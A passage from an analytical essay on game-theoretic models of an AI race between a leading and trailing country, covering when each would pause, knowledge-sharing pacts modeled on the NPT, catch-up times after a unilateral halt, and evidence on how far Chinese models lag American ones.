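| Gap of 0.2 | Any C | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.38 |
| Gap of 0.2, W cut to 0.7 | Any C | 0.65 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Gap of 0.2, σ raised to 0.2 | Any C | 0.70 | 1.57 | 3.63 |

The last two rows show what would make both sides more willing to stop. If losing is less bad, each side has less to gain by racing. If nobody knows what it takes to build superintelligence, a sprint is less likely to decide the result.

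Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. The next table applies their scheme to the first two settings.

| World | Stable outcome | C with no gap | C with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Subversion | Leader stops, follower races | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Trust | Both stop or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
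| Safe Harmony | Both stop | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

The trust dilemma disappears in the last column. Once C passes 1.35, a leader that far ahead stops whatever the follower does, and the follower can count on that. With these settings, the trust dilemma exists only when the gap is smaller than about 0.13. When the gap is larger, a mutual pause depends on whether the follower fears catastrophe enough to give up a chance of overtaking a leader that has stopped.

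### Why the follower is harder to persuade

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and C is 2. If both sides pause, the leader's expected payoff is 0.88 and the follower's is 0.12. If the follower races while the leader pauses, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.21 even after accounting for the danger. The leader still prefers to pause, because pausing alone gives it 0.51 and racing too would give it 0.45. So the leader pauses, the follower races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

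At the same level of danger, this follower would join the pause if losing were worth at least 0.34 instead of 0. This is Tan's argument for sharing the prize, applied to a race between unequal rivals. Better inspections would not persuade the follower to pause, because it already knows that the leader has stopped and races for that reason.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives the prediction some support, since players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development. In its game, both players do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe once the accumulated risk passes about 13%. But if they must choose one policy for the whole game, mutual safety is stable only above about 52%, because below that a player gains by being the only unsafe one. Mutual unsafe development is stable up to about 92%, so between about 52% and 92% either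 outcome could last.

### How likely must a catastrophe be?

Roussel and colleagues keep the risk from racing at 15% and ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before stopping is worthwhile. Their formulas are less useful for asking how likely a catastrophe would have to be, because they assume that a party taking a smaller risk also gains less speed by racing. As the risk approaches zero, the threshold for C between equals never rises above 4, so equal parties with a C above 4 would agree to stop even over a one-in-a-million danger. In reality, a party might be able to race very fast at little risk, or believe that it could.

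We can separate the two by keeping the speed gained from racing at its level in the example and changing only the risk. A party then joins a mutual pause if the risk multiplied by (1 + C) is at least 0.78Q. The table gives the smallest chance of catastrophe at which each party would join.

| How bad a catastrophe is | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Either of two equals | Follower, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
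| No worse than losing (C = 0) | 9.3% | 39% | 68% |
| C = 1 | 4.6% | 19% | 34% |
| C = 9 | 0.9% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| C = 99 | 0.09% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In every row, the risk that makes a pause worthwhile is more than seven times as large for the follower as for the leader. Both figures fall quickly as the catastrophe gets worse. If a government considers the drop from defeat to human extinction 99 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat, a risk of less than 1% is enough that it should join a mutual pause, even from second place. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction should demand much more evidence of danger before joining.

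### What the model makes too easy

Roussel and colleagues' version of a pause is unusually effective and puts the party that pauses at an unusually small disadvantage. That party still competes and can still win. With a gap of 0.2, a leader that pauses alone wins 62% of the time. A leader that halted completely would lose its lead if the follower kept going for long enough, which takes about a year in Gan's main scenario. The threshold of 1.35 for stopping alone therefore fits a modest slowdown better than a long halt.

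The pause also removes the danger completely, because a winner that has paused always builds safe superintelligence. If a 5% chance of catastrophe remained after a mutual pause, and the handicap stayed the same, two equals would join when C reached 2.69 instead of 1.59. If a pause produced little safety research, the catastrophe would have to be much worse for joining to be worthwhile.

Roussel and colleagues also assume that the gap stays the same during the pause, whereas Gan expects it to shrink. In Gan's model, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a mutual pause needs less than six after two years in which both sides comply. If a mutual pause halved the gap in Roussel and colleagues' example from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader would join only if C were at least 0.65, rather than at any C. The follower's threshold would fall from 3.56 to 0.92. The leader may therefore have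 to let the follower catch up somewhat to get its agreement, and would accept this if it feared catastrophe enough.

Each side also chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two companies can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. When the danger is low and a condition on the companies' patience holds, the only equilibrium starting from equal positions is to race forever. At middling levels of danger, either racing or pacing can last, and at high levels only pacing can. Patience and faster progress in safety both favor pacing, but the companies may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

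*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found pacing harder to sustain in a game of this kind when companies can hide their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that information makes a race more dangerous. The findings may differ because, once there is an agreement to keep, each party also needs to see its rival's progress to tell whether the rival is cheating.

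Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. A third country might join the race, which they expect would make pauses harder to sustain. The loser might later build its own superintelligence, bringing back the danger the winner had avoided. Government leaders also have elections and rivals at home to think about, and may not choose what is best for the country.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

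In the model, both sides attach the same cost, C, to a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues leave disagreement about C to future work, but some of its effects follow from their thresholds, since each side's choice depends on its own C and on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose the gap is 0.2, the leader puts C at 5 and the follower puts it at 1. The leader stops and the follower races, so the more worried party makes the whole sacrifice for safety. If instead the leader puts C at 1 and the follower puts it at 5, each will stop if the other does, but not alone. This is a trust dilemma, which inspections could help resolve.

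That second case still requires the leader to believe that racing is risky. A leader who shares Trump's view that the danger is not real will refuse at any value of C. Such a leader might change their mind if shown evidence that a loss of control could happen, but not if warned about how terrible it would be.

Neither side can easily learn what the other believes. A follower that put C at 1 would gain if the leader stopped, so it has reason to sound worried whether or not it is. A leader's reassuring statements have the same weakness. The Chinese foreign ministry's remark about keeping AI from "getting out of control" is therefore weak evidence that China would keep an agreement.

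Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, which would make a pause more likely. They cite the 2023 open letter, polls of Americans, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit that year. China signed the declaration, but most of the evidence comes from the United States and its allies. In their model, the follower's beliefs are usually the obstacle to a pause, so evidence about the Chinese government's beliefs would be more useful. The American government has also become less worried since Biden's order.

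The rivals may also disagree about which of them is more careful. A party that believes its own AI is safer has an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium." The premium equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe costs 100 and the investment costs 1, a party that thought itself one percentage point safer than its rival would want to deploy first even if the AI were otherwise worthless. This motive grows stronger as the catastrophe gets worse, and both sides can have it at once, although at most one of them can be right about being safer.

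The premium raises the amount of trust that a mutual pause requires, but the pause can still be a good idea. In the same example with a prize worth 10, suppose again that the outcome is worth 0 if nobody deploys. If a party thinks each side has an 80% chance of building safe AI, it should stop once it is 21% confident that its rival will stop too. If it thinks the rival's chance is only 70%, it needs to be 40% confident. Amodei's belief that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones is therefore consistent with his willingness to join a verifiable global pause.

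## Why a follower might agree to stop, or stop first

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a clear lead will join a mutual pause at a much lower level of danger than its follower will. A leader that wants a pause may therefore have to offer the follower some other reason to stop. One proposal is to give the follower knowledge in exchange for stopping. Another is to convince a follower that cannot win to stop of its own accord, because it would lose either way and stopping would reduce the danger.

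### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a deal modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise and helps them run their reactors safely. In the AI version, the follower stops racing for a decisive breakthrough, and the leader shares its lesser discoveries.

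The model is a game between two states. Each round has four steps:

1. Each state chooses whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states.
3. If a discovery turns out to be the breakthrough, the race ends. The winner gains something in every later round and the loser pays something. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.
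4. If the race continues, the state that knows more decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

If only one state has a discovery, it gets a fixed amount of value from it each round. Once both states have it, they split that value equally, so the leader gives up half the value of any discovery it shares.

Under the pact, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share when it reaches the breakthrough. If the leader ever fails to share before then, or the follower ever does research, both return to racing permanently.

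This threat makes the pact self-enforcing. The follower keeps learning without doing its own research, and the leader is certain to win. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader does research and the follower receives only technology that the leader has already tried. Either side would lose these benefits by cheating.

### Why the gap has to be the right size

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per round, the breakthrough brings the winner 1 per round, and losing costs 4 per round. The result depends on how many discoveries the follower is behind:

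- **One behind:** The follower refuses. Its chance of overtaking the leader is too good to trade for a supply of older discoveries.
- **Two behind:** Both sides keep the pact.
- **Three or more behind:** The leader stops sharing, because the follower is no longer much of a threat.

When the follower is so far behind that it has no realistic chance, the leader is tempted to break the pact. By withholding one discovery, the leader keeps an extra 0.45 per round for good. Each round in the example counts 5% less than the one before, so this is worth about 8.6 in total. The leader would lose only about 6.4 from the race that follows, partly because of the follower's accidents and partly because the follower would learn slightly faster than under the pact.

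Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when discoveries come quickly, each one is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the stakes of the race are high. Ordinary discoveries must also be valuable enough that a follower would keep researching however far behind it was. If they are worth less, a large gap is no obstacle, because a distant follower drops out on its own. A large gap can also work if accidents are harmful enough that the leader will keep sharing just to prevent the follower from causing one. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, no gap works.

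High stakes help the pact hold. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the follower would accept the pact whatever the gap, but the leader would always break it. A leader pays only if it is afraid of losing, so the leader with the most room to slow down may therefore be the least willing to pay its follower to slow down.

### Why knowledge can work better than money

The leader could send money instead, but then each discovery the leader made would widen the gap. Eventually the follower would be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing shortly before that point. The leader would expect that and stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal would fail from the start. Stafford and Trager find that this happens when discoveries come quickly but the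 breakthrough is a long way off. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to resume the race.

The same reasoning applies to selling a follower access to an AI model over the internet. The leader would reveal less this way than by explaining how the model works, but it could cut off access once the follower had fallen too far behind to respond.

The pact can sometimes hold even when one side can hide its research. Stafford and Trager tried a version in which the follower can do research secretly but cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. The follower may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is many rounds away, but this offers little reassurance to a leader that thinks superintelligence is near. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it has to share them on a fixed schedule. If bad luck leaves it with nothing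 to share, the follower cannot distinguish this from cheating, and the deal collapses.

### What the trade leaves out

Under the pact, only the follower pauses, while the leader continues to the breakthrough. The model includes accidents along the way but not a catastrophe caused by the breakthrough itself. People who fear losing control of superintelligence would want the leader to stop too.

If the leader stopped too, it would have no new discoveries to replace the ones it gave away. Each discovery it shared would narrow the gap, until the follower had caught up and the leader had none left to offer. A mutual pause would need other incentives, such as trade, security guarantees or the medical benefits of existing AI.

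The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some evidence that followers are more likely to agree to stop if the leaders compensate them. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading, but countries without nuclear weapons objected that they were getting nothing in return. Several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the final text guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could develop nuclear weapons and only nine that have them.

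Scholars disagree about how much the trade contributed. Some countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and some studies suggest that civilian assistance made countries more likely to seek a bomb. The treaty is also a poor precedent for a powerful rival, because China already had the bomb and the treaty allowed it to keep its weapons.

### When a follower cuts corners

A follower that refuses to stop might use a new technology before learning to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when this happens. In the paper's model, each of two states can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both, and losing is worth −e, where e measures the enmity between the states. Because e lies between 0 and 1, a disaster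 is always worse than losing.

A simpler calculation shows why enmity matters. Suppose a follower is sure to lose unless it gambles once on an unsafe technology. Let r be the chance that the gamble causes a disaster, and p the chance that it ends the race at all, through either victory or disaster. The follower should gamble if

e × p > r

If r is 11% and p is 30%, a follower with an enmity of 0.6 should gamble, since 0.6 × 0.3 is 0.18, which is more than r. If its enmity is 0.3, the product is only 0.09 and it should accept defeat.

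In the full model, the follower may also catch up by waiting, and the leader may rush to finish before the follower causes a disaster, but the main result is similar. A follower takes the gamble only if it is both hostile enough to care about losing and capable enough to have a decent chance of winning.

A hostile and capable follower can become more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from technology it understands better. A close race with such a follower may therefore be safer than one in which it trails. If the follower is less hostile or less capable, the danger rises when it catches up. A pause that freezes the gap keeps the follower behind, so a hostile and capable one may be at its most reckless when the pause ends.

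The model also gives a reason to be cautious about offering a follower safety research in return for stopping. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states immediately deploy their most powerful technology if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Just above that level, the follower can be content to wait. Research that lowered the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A much larger reduction would make the race safer.

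### Stopping because the race is lost

The strategy in *Pause From Behind*, where the follower stops without any deal, requires four things to be true of the follower:

1. It cannot reach superintelligence first if both sides continue at their current speeds.
2. The leader will not become cautious enough to let it overtake.
3. It would rather survive under a victorious leader than suffer a catastrophe.
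4. The first side to reach superintelligence gains control of the world, so the follower gets no consolation prize for continuing.

Three more conditions make it sensible for the leader to slow down in response:

1. The follower has stopped, and the leader will know if it resumes.
2. With current methods, the follower cannot catch up after resuming, as long as the leader resumes too.
3. Nobody will discover a new method during the pause that would let the follower catch up.

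In the earlier example, winning is worth 1, losing 0.3 and catastrophe 0. A follower with no chance of winning expects 0.24 if the leader races at a 20% risk of catastrophe, and 0.285 if the leader slows down and cuts the risk to 5%. The follower therefore gains by stopping even if the leader has only a small chance of slowing down in response. The leader also gains by slowing down, because it still wins if there is no catastrophe, and its expected value rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

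The argument is valid if all the conditions hold, but small departures from them can change whether the follower should stop. A follower with a 5% chance of winning has an expected value of 0.268 from racing, and should stop only if it is at least 62% confident that the leader will slow down in response. If its chance of winning is above about 8%, it should keep racing even if it is certain the leader would slow down.

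It may also be hard for a follower to know that it has lost, since the leader's best systems may be secret. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In such a race, a follower that slightly misjudges the gap could give up when it still had a real chance of winning, or take dangerous risks when it had none. China apparently expects to catch up, so it is unlikely to see itself in the essay's description.

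Finishing second may also be worth something, because a follower with its own advanced AI might be able to defend itself or bargain, though Tan expects the loser's share to be close to zero in a winner-take-all race. If continuing raised the value of losing from 0.3 to more than about 0.36, the follower in the example would continue even if stopping were certain to slow the leader.

A follower that fears domination more than catastrophe has a reason to keep racing instead. If losing is worth −0.5 and catastrophe is still worth 0, it expects −0.4 when the leader races and −0.475 when the leader slows down, because a safer race makes losing more likely. The essay acknowledges this possibility, which *Safety Not Guaranteed* excludes by assuming that catastrophe is worse than losing.

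A leader known to be careful might slow down even if the follower doesn't stop, which gives the follower a reason to keep going and overtake it. The follower is most willing to stop first when it expects the leader to race, but stopping achieves something only if the leader then changes course.

In May 2026 the essay's author added a note largely withdrawing the argument, having come to think that AI might not advance smoothly enough for the argument to work and that a short pause would not come close to solving alignment. The first objection is serious because a sudden advance could overturn a lead that had looked safe. The second is weaker if the follower stays stopped, since the leader could then wait longer.

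### Whether the leader believes the halt

A follower that stops first is counting on the leader to notice and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two equal companies, each of which can stop permanently. When the danger is high enough, the companies face a trust dilemma. If each can immediately see whether the other has stopped, a company can safely stop first because its rival will then want to stop too.

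If the news arrives late, each company would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If it arrives very late, both may race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its rival will never stop, and when that suspicion is strong enough, disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help, because it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for its rival to stop first.

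A real follower can restart its research, so its halt is less credible than a permanent one. *Pause From Behind* suggests that the follower could reveal more about its work or deliberately handicap itself, for example by dismantling some of its data centers in front of inspectors.

In 1958 the Soviet Union unilaterally halted nuclear tests right after finishing a large series of them. The US government gave it little credit and took almost five months to offer a halt of its own. A follower that stops at such a point gives up little at first.

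Some evidence suggests that restraint by one side can encourage restraint by the other. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race, by changing what the rival expects to gain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played a racing game in pairs. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

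The researchers found this pattern only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and they warn that it may not be causal. The players also risked only their own winnings. A country deciding whether to match a rival's halt would risk much more and have less reliable information about what the rival had done.

### Telling the follower's motives apart

A follower may agree to stop because it fears a catastrophe, wants relief from a losing race, needs time to catch up, or expects payment. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* combines the first two, citing Xi's stated concern about AI's risks and China's losing position. But each motive would lead a follower to seek different terms and to leave the agreement at a different point.

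| Motive | Terms the follower would seek | When it would be tempted to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Strict limits on both sides until AI is safer | It decides that the danger is small |
| Relief from a losing race | A promise that the leader will slow down too | It sees a new chance to win |
| Time to catch up | A halt to the largest training runs, with few limits on chips, hiring or copying | It has caught up |
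| Payment | Technology, trade or security guarantees | The leader stops paying, or racing becomes worth more |

A follower has reason to sound worried whatever its motive, so a leader would learn more about that motive by offering a choice of terms than by asking. One offer might stop only large training runs, while another might also limit new chips and research on better algorithms. A follower that wanted time to catch up would accept the narrow deal and resist the broad one. A follower that was frightened, or that had given up on winning, should accept the broad deal without much compensation. A follower that mainly wanted compensation would accept either deal if compensated enough.

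Fear and resignation are harder to tell apart, since both make a follower willing to accept a pause that keeps it behind. The follower's behavior at home may help distinguish them. A frightened government has reason to restrain its own riskiest projects and fund safety research before any agreement, while one that has only given up on winning is more concerned about what the leader builds.

A government might refuse the broad deal in good faith. It could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still be unwilling to stay second forever, particularly if it expects the leader to dominate it. China's objections to American chip restrictions are consistent with a fear of domination, but also with a wish to catch up or a demand for compensation. Beijing's public statements cannot show which of these motives matters most.

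The leader may not need to be sure of the follower's motive if the terms give the follower a continuing reason to comply. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the follower keeps its promise in return for payment and doesn't have to fear the breakthrough. Payment could be more dependable than fear, which might fade after a few quiet years, but only while the leader can afford it.

Even a follower that wants to catch up may keep every promise it makes. In one equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two companies avoid disaster because the leader at some point stops and waits while the follower races until it catches up. Only the more advanced company's technology creates danger in that model, so the follower adds none by catching up. The leader can tolerate this because both companies earn profits throughout and neither can win outright. The leader would have much more to fear from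 a follower catching up during a pause if the first company to build superintelligence would dominate the other.

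## Does the follower catch up while the leader stands still?

If the leader stops alone, the follower will eventually catch up, and the time this takes limits how long the leader can stop without losing its lead. Gan calculates that time from the follower's progress through its own research and through diffusion from the leader.

### How fast a halted leader loses its lead

Suppose the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G, the follower advances by a + δG per month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

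G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

This reaches zero when

t = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u is what the follower gains from diffusion in the month the leader stops, divided by what it gains from its own research.

If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The catch-up time is therefore (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times the lag. That multiple is 1 without diffusion and rises as diffusion becomes more important.

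If the follower starts six months behind and takes twelve months to catch up, the multiple is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt and closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. After three months 59% of the gap remains, after six months 31%, and after nine months 12%. By the end of the year the follower is moving at only a fifth of its original speed, because it has nothing left to copy.

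A follower that relied entirely on its own research would not slow down when the leader paused, so it would close a six-month gap in six months. Pausing is therefore most dangerous when the follower depends least on the leader. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as compute and capability grow, gives the same figures of twelve and six months. If the follower also had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, because it would have more compute than the leader had at the same stage.

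The twelve-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's model, so its results can't confirm that figure. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimated that China was four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to fit this catch-up time and a six-month lag. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% of China's progress if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight. Scher and colleagues guess that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which would imply either a shorter lag or much less dependence on diffusion.

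### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the leader keeps advancing at speed v, the gap changes by v − a − δG each month and moves toward (v − a)/δ. The leader stays ahead indefinitely if v is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research, because the follower cannot copy discoveries that the leader has not made. If v is lower, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

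In the six-month example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's normal speed. The leader could therefore slow down by almost 80% without ever losing first place, but its lead would shrink. At half speed, the gap would fall toward 37% of its original size, and the catch-up time would fall from twelve months to about seven. A leader that slowed down first and later found it needed to stop completely could stay stopped for less time before the follower caught up.

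In the full model, the leader normally uses half of its compute for capability research. It could cut that share to about 0.86% and stay ahead, because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so even a very small share produces some progress. If the leader cuts its share to 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

Staying barely ahead does little for safety. At the smallest share that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes, with safety research at its usual level, the chance of a global catastrophe is 72%, compared with 80% in a full race. Development takes almost four years instead of 18 months, and the follower keeps building more capable AI throughout. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

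### Limits at home that raise the danger abroad

Gan also compares several limits a government could put on its own developers while the follower races on. The scenario starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one country's AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Limit on the leader | Catastrophe caused by the leader | Catastrophe caused by the follower | Total |
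|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Twelve-month halt with more safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 41% | 16% | 57% |
| Twelve-month halt with all compute serving customers | 53% | 18% | 71% |
| Only older models may assist AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| Cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe | 49% | 47% | 97% |

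(Some totals differ slightly from the sum because of rounding.)

When Gan considers the leader's program by itself, the last two limits make it safer. The cap lowers the program's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68%. But both limits slow the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is most capable, so the follower draws close at the most dangerous stage. The world then faces two highly capable programs for longer.

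This result poses a problem for the AI Futures Project, which considers a cap on risk the best form of domestic regulation because slowing down matters most near the end of the race. It estimated that such a cap could reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. But the group would loosen the cap if China sped up, while Gan's cap stays fixed. A government that set a cap without watching the follower would run the risk Gan describes.

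The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs. If both programs instead run to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a full race, 99% with the cap, 97% with the rule about older models and 94% with a twelve-month halt that includes safety research. Neither the cap nor the rule then raises the risk, but the leader can do little to lower it unless the follower also becomes more careful.

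### Making the lead last longer

A leader can gain more time by slowing the follower's research or by reducing diffusion. In Gan's scenario, the leader pauses for as long as it can without being overtaken and does safety research throughout.

| Change | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe after the longest possible pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
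| Follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

The two changes to research represent restrictions on chips, and the change to diffusion represents better protection of the leader's methods. Gan does not estimate the cost or feasibility of either measure.

These gains are modest compared with Amodei's prediction that chip restrictions could significantly widen the American lead over three to five years. But Gan takes the initial gap as given and examines only how long it lasts. Years of controls before a pause could also make that initial gap larger.

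Whether it is better to cut the follower's research or to cut diffusion depends on how much the follower copies. A small cut in its research, such as 10%, adds about 10% of the lag to the catch-up time, while the same cut in diffusion adds about 10% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, each cut adds about 0.6 months. If the lag were eight months and the catch-up time still twelve, the follower would be copying less, so the research cut would add about 0.8 months and the diffusion cut about 0.4.

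### How far behind Chinese models are

Most available estimates measure the lag by comparing release dates. The research group Epoch AI rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate score. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored about 145, which OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

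The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It cautioned that the newer result does not predict whether such models will match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026.

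Other estimates compare scores at a single moment. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages do not translate directly into months, because a model that is far behind may score almost as well as the leader on an easy benchmark.

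How Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A week later, British and American government evaluators released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. K3's overall score was 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government worried about cyberattacks should give more weight to the government test than to the benchmarks Moonshot selected.

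Sources also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says that Moonshot's next model matched one American model within 93 days but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

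A lag can even shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones, with an average gap of 8 points. It also found that the best models had been improving by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gap would be a lag of almost seven months. One possible explanation is that the leaders sped up in 2026, in which case a four-month lag now may be as large a gap in capability as a seven-month lag was before.

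Lags of four to nine months are broadly consistent with the six months that Gan uses. These lags are measured between released models, so they would not reflect any stronger system that a company was keeping private. They also cannot establish how long a follower would take to catch up with a paused leader, because no leader has stopped long enough for anyone to observe it.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

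Chinese developers can copy American ones by reading their published research, stealing their secrets or training on their models' answers (distillation). Distillation would remain possible during a unilateral pause because the leader would keep serving its existing models to customers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a memo, Fudan University (2026) disputes this framing, arguing that Washington wants to keep access to advanced AI aligned with American interests. However, the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds evidence in Chinese research papers of a deliberate effort to copy American models' step-by-step reasoning. Some of the papers describe ways to avoid detection.

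The number of exchanges shows that copying was extensive, but not how much it improved the Chinese models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation mostly provides starting data. The large improvements come later, when developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese laboratories could also pay domestic experts to write the starting data, though that would be slower and more expensive.

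If this is right, blocking distillation would raise Chinese developers' costs without stopping them, and their own research would account for more of their progress than in Gan's scenario. They would then catch up faster after an American halt. In Gan's model, the follower catches up in 9.1 months if diffusion supplies 61% of its initial progress, and in 7.6 months if it supplies 41%. No one has published a direct estimate of this share. Gan's figure of 81% follows from the AI Futures Project's judgments about the lag and the catch-up time.

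Distillation is also only one way a follower can learn from the leader. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms as well as to American models' answers. A company that blocked every suspicious account could still lose its methods in other ways.

### Chips and compute

American developers have far more compute than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu developed GLM-5.2, the model that AISI found to be only four to seven months behind. Such a short lag with so little compute suggests heavy copying, very efficient research, or both.

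Gan's scenario probably understates the follower's compute. In it, the follower's own research moves at 13% of the leader's speed, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Astral Codex Ten assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. In Gan's model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research at about 32% of the leader's speed. If it were still six months behind, it would catch up in roughly eight to nine months. This assumes that Chinese researchers use their chips as productively as American ones and that China's compute is not split among too many rival companies.

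American export controls are meant to preserve the gap in compute, but their effect is hard to measure because nobody outside China knows which chips Chinese developers use. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on chips from China's Huawei. American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, whereas JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says it was reportedly trained on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's technical report does not identify the training chips.

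If DeepSeek depended on smuggled chips, stricter enforcement of export controls could slow it down considerably while the leader pauses. If it can train competitive models on Huawei chips, the controls protect the leader less, and that protection can shrink further as Chinese manufacturers improve.

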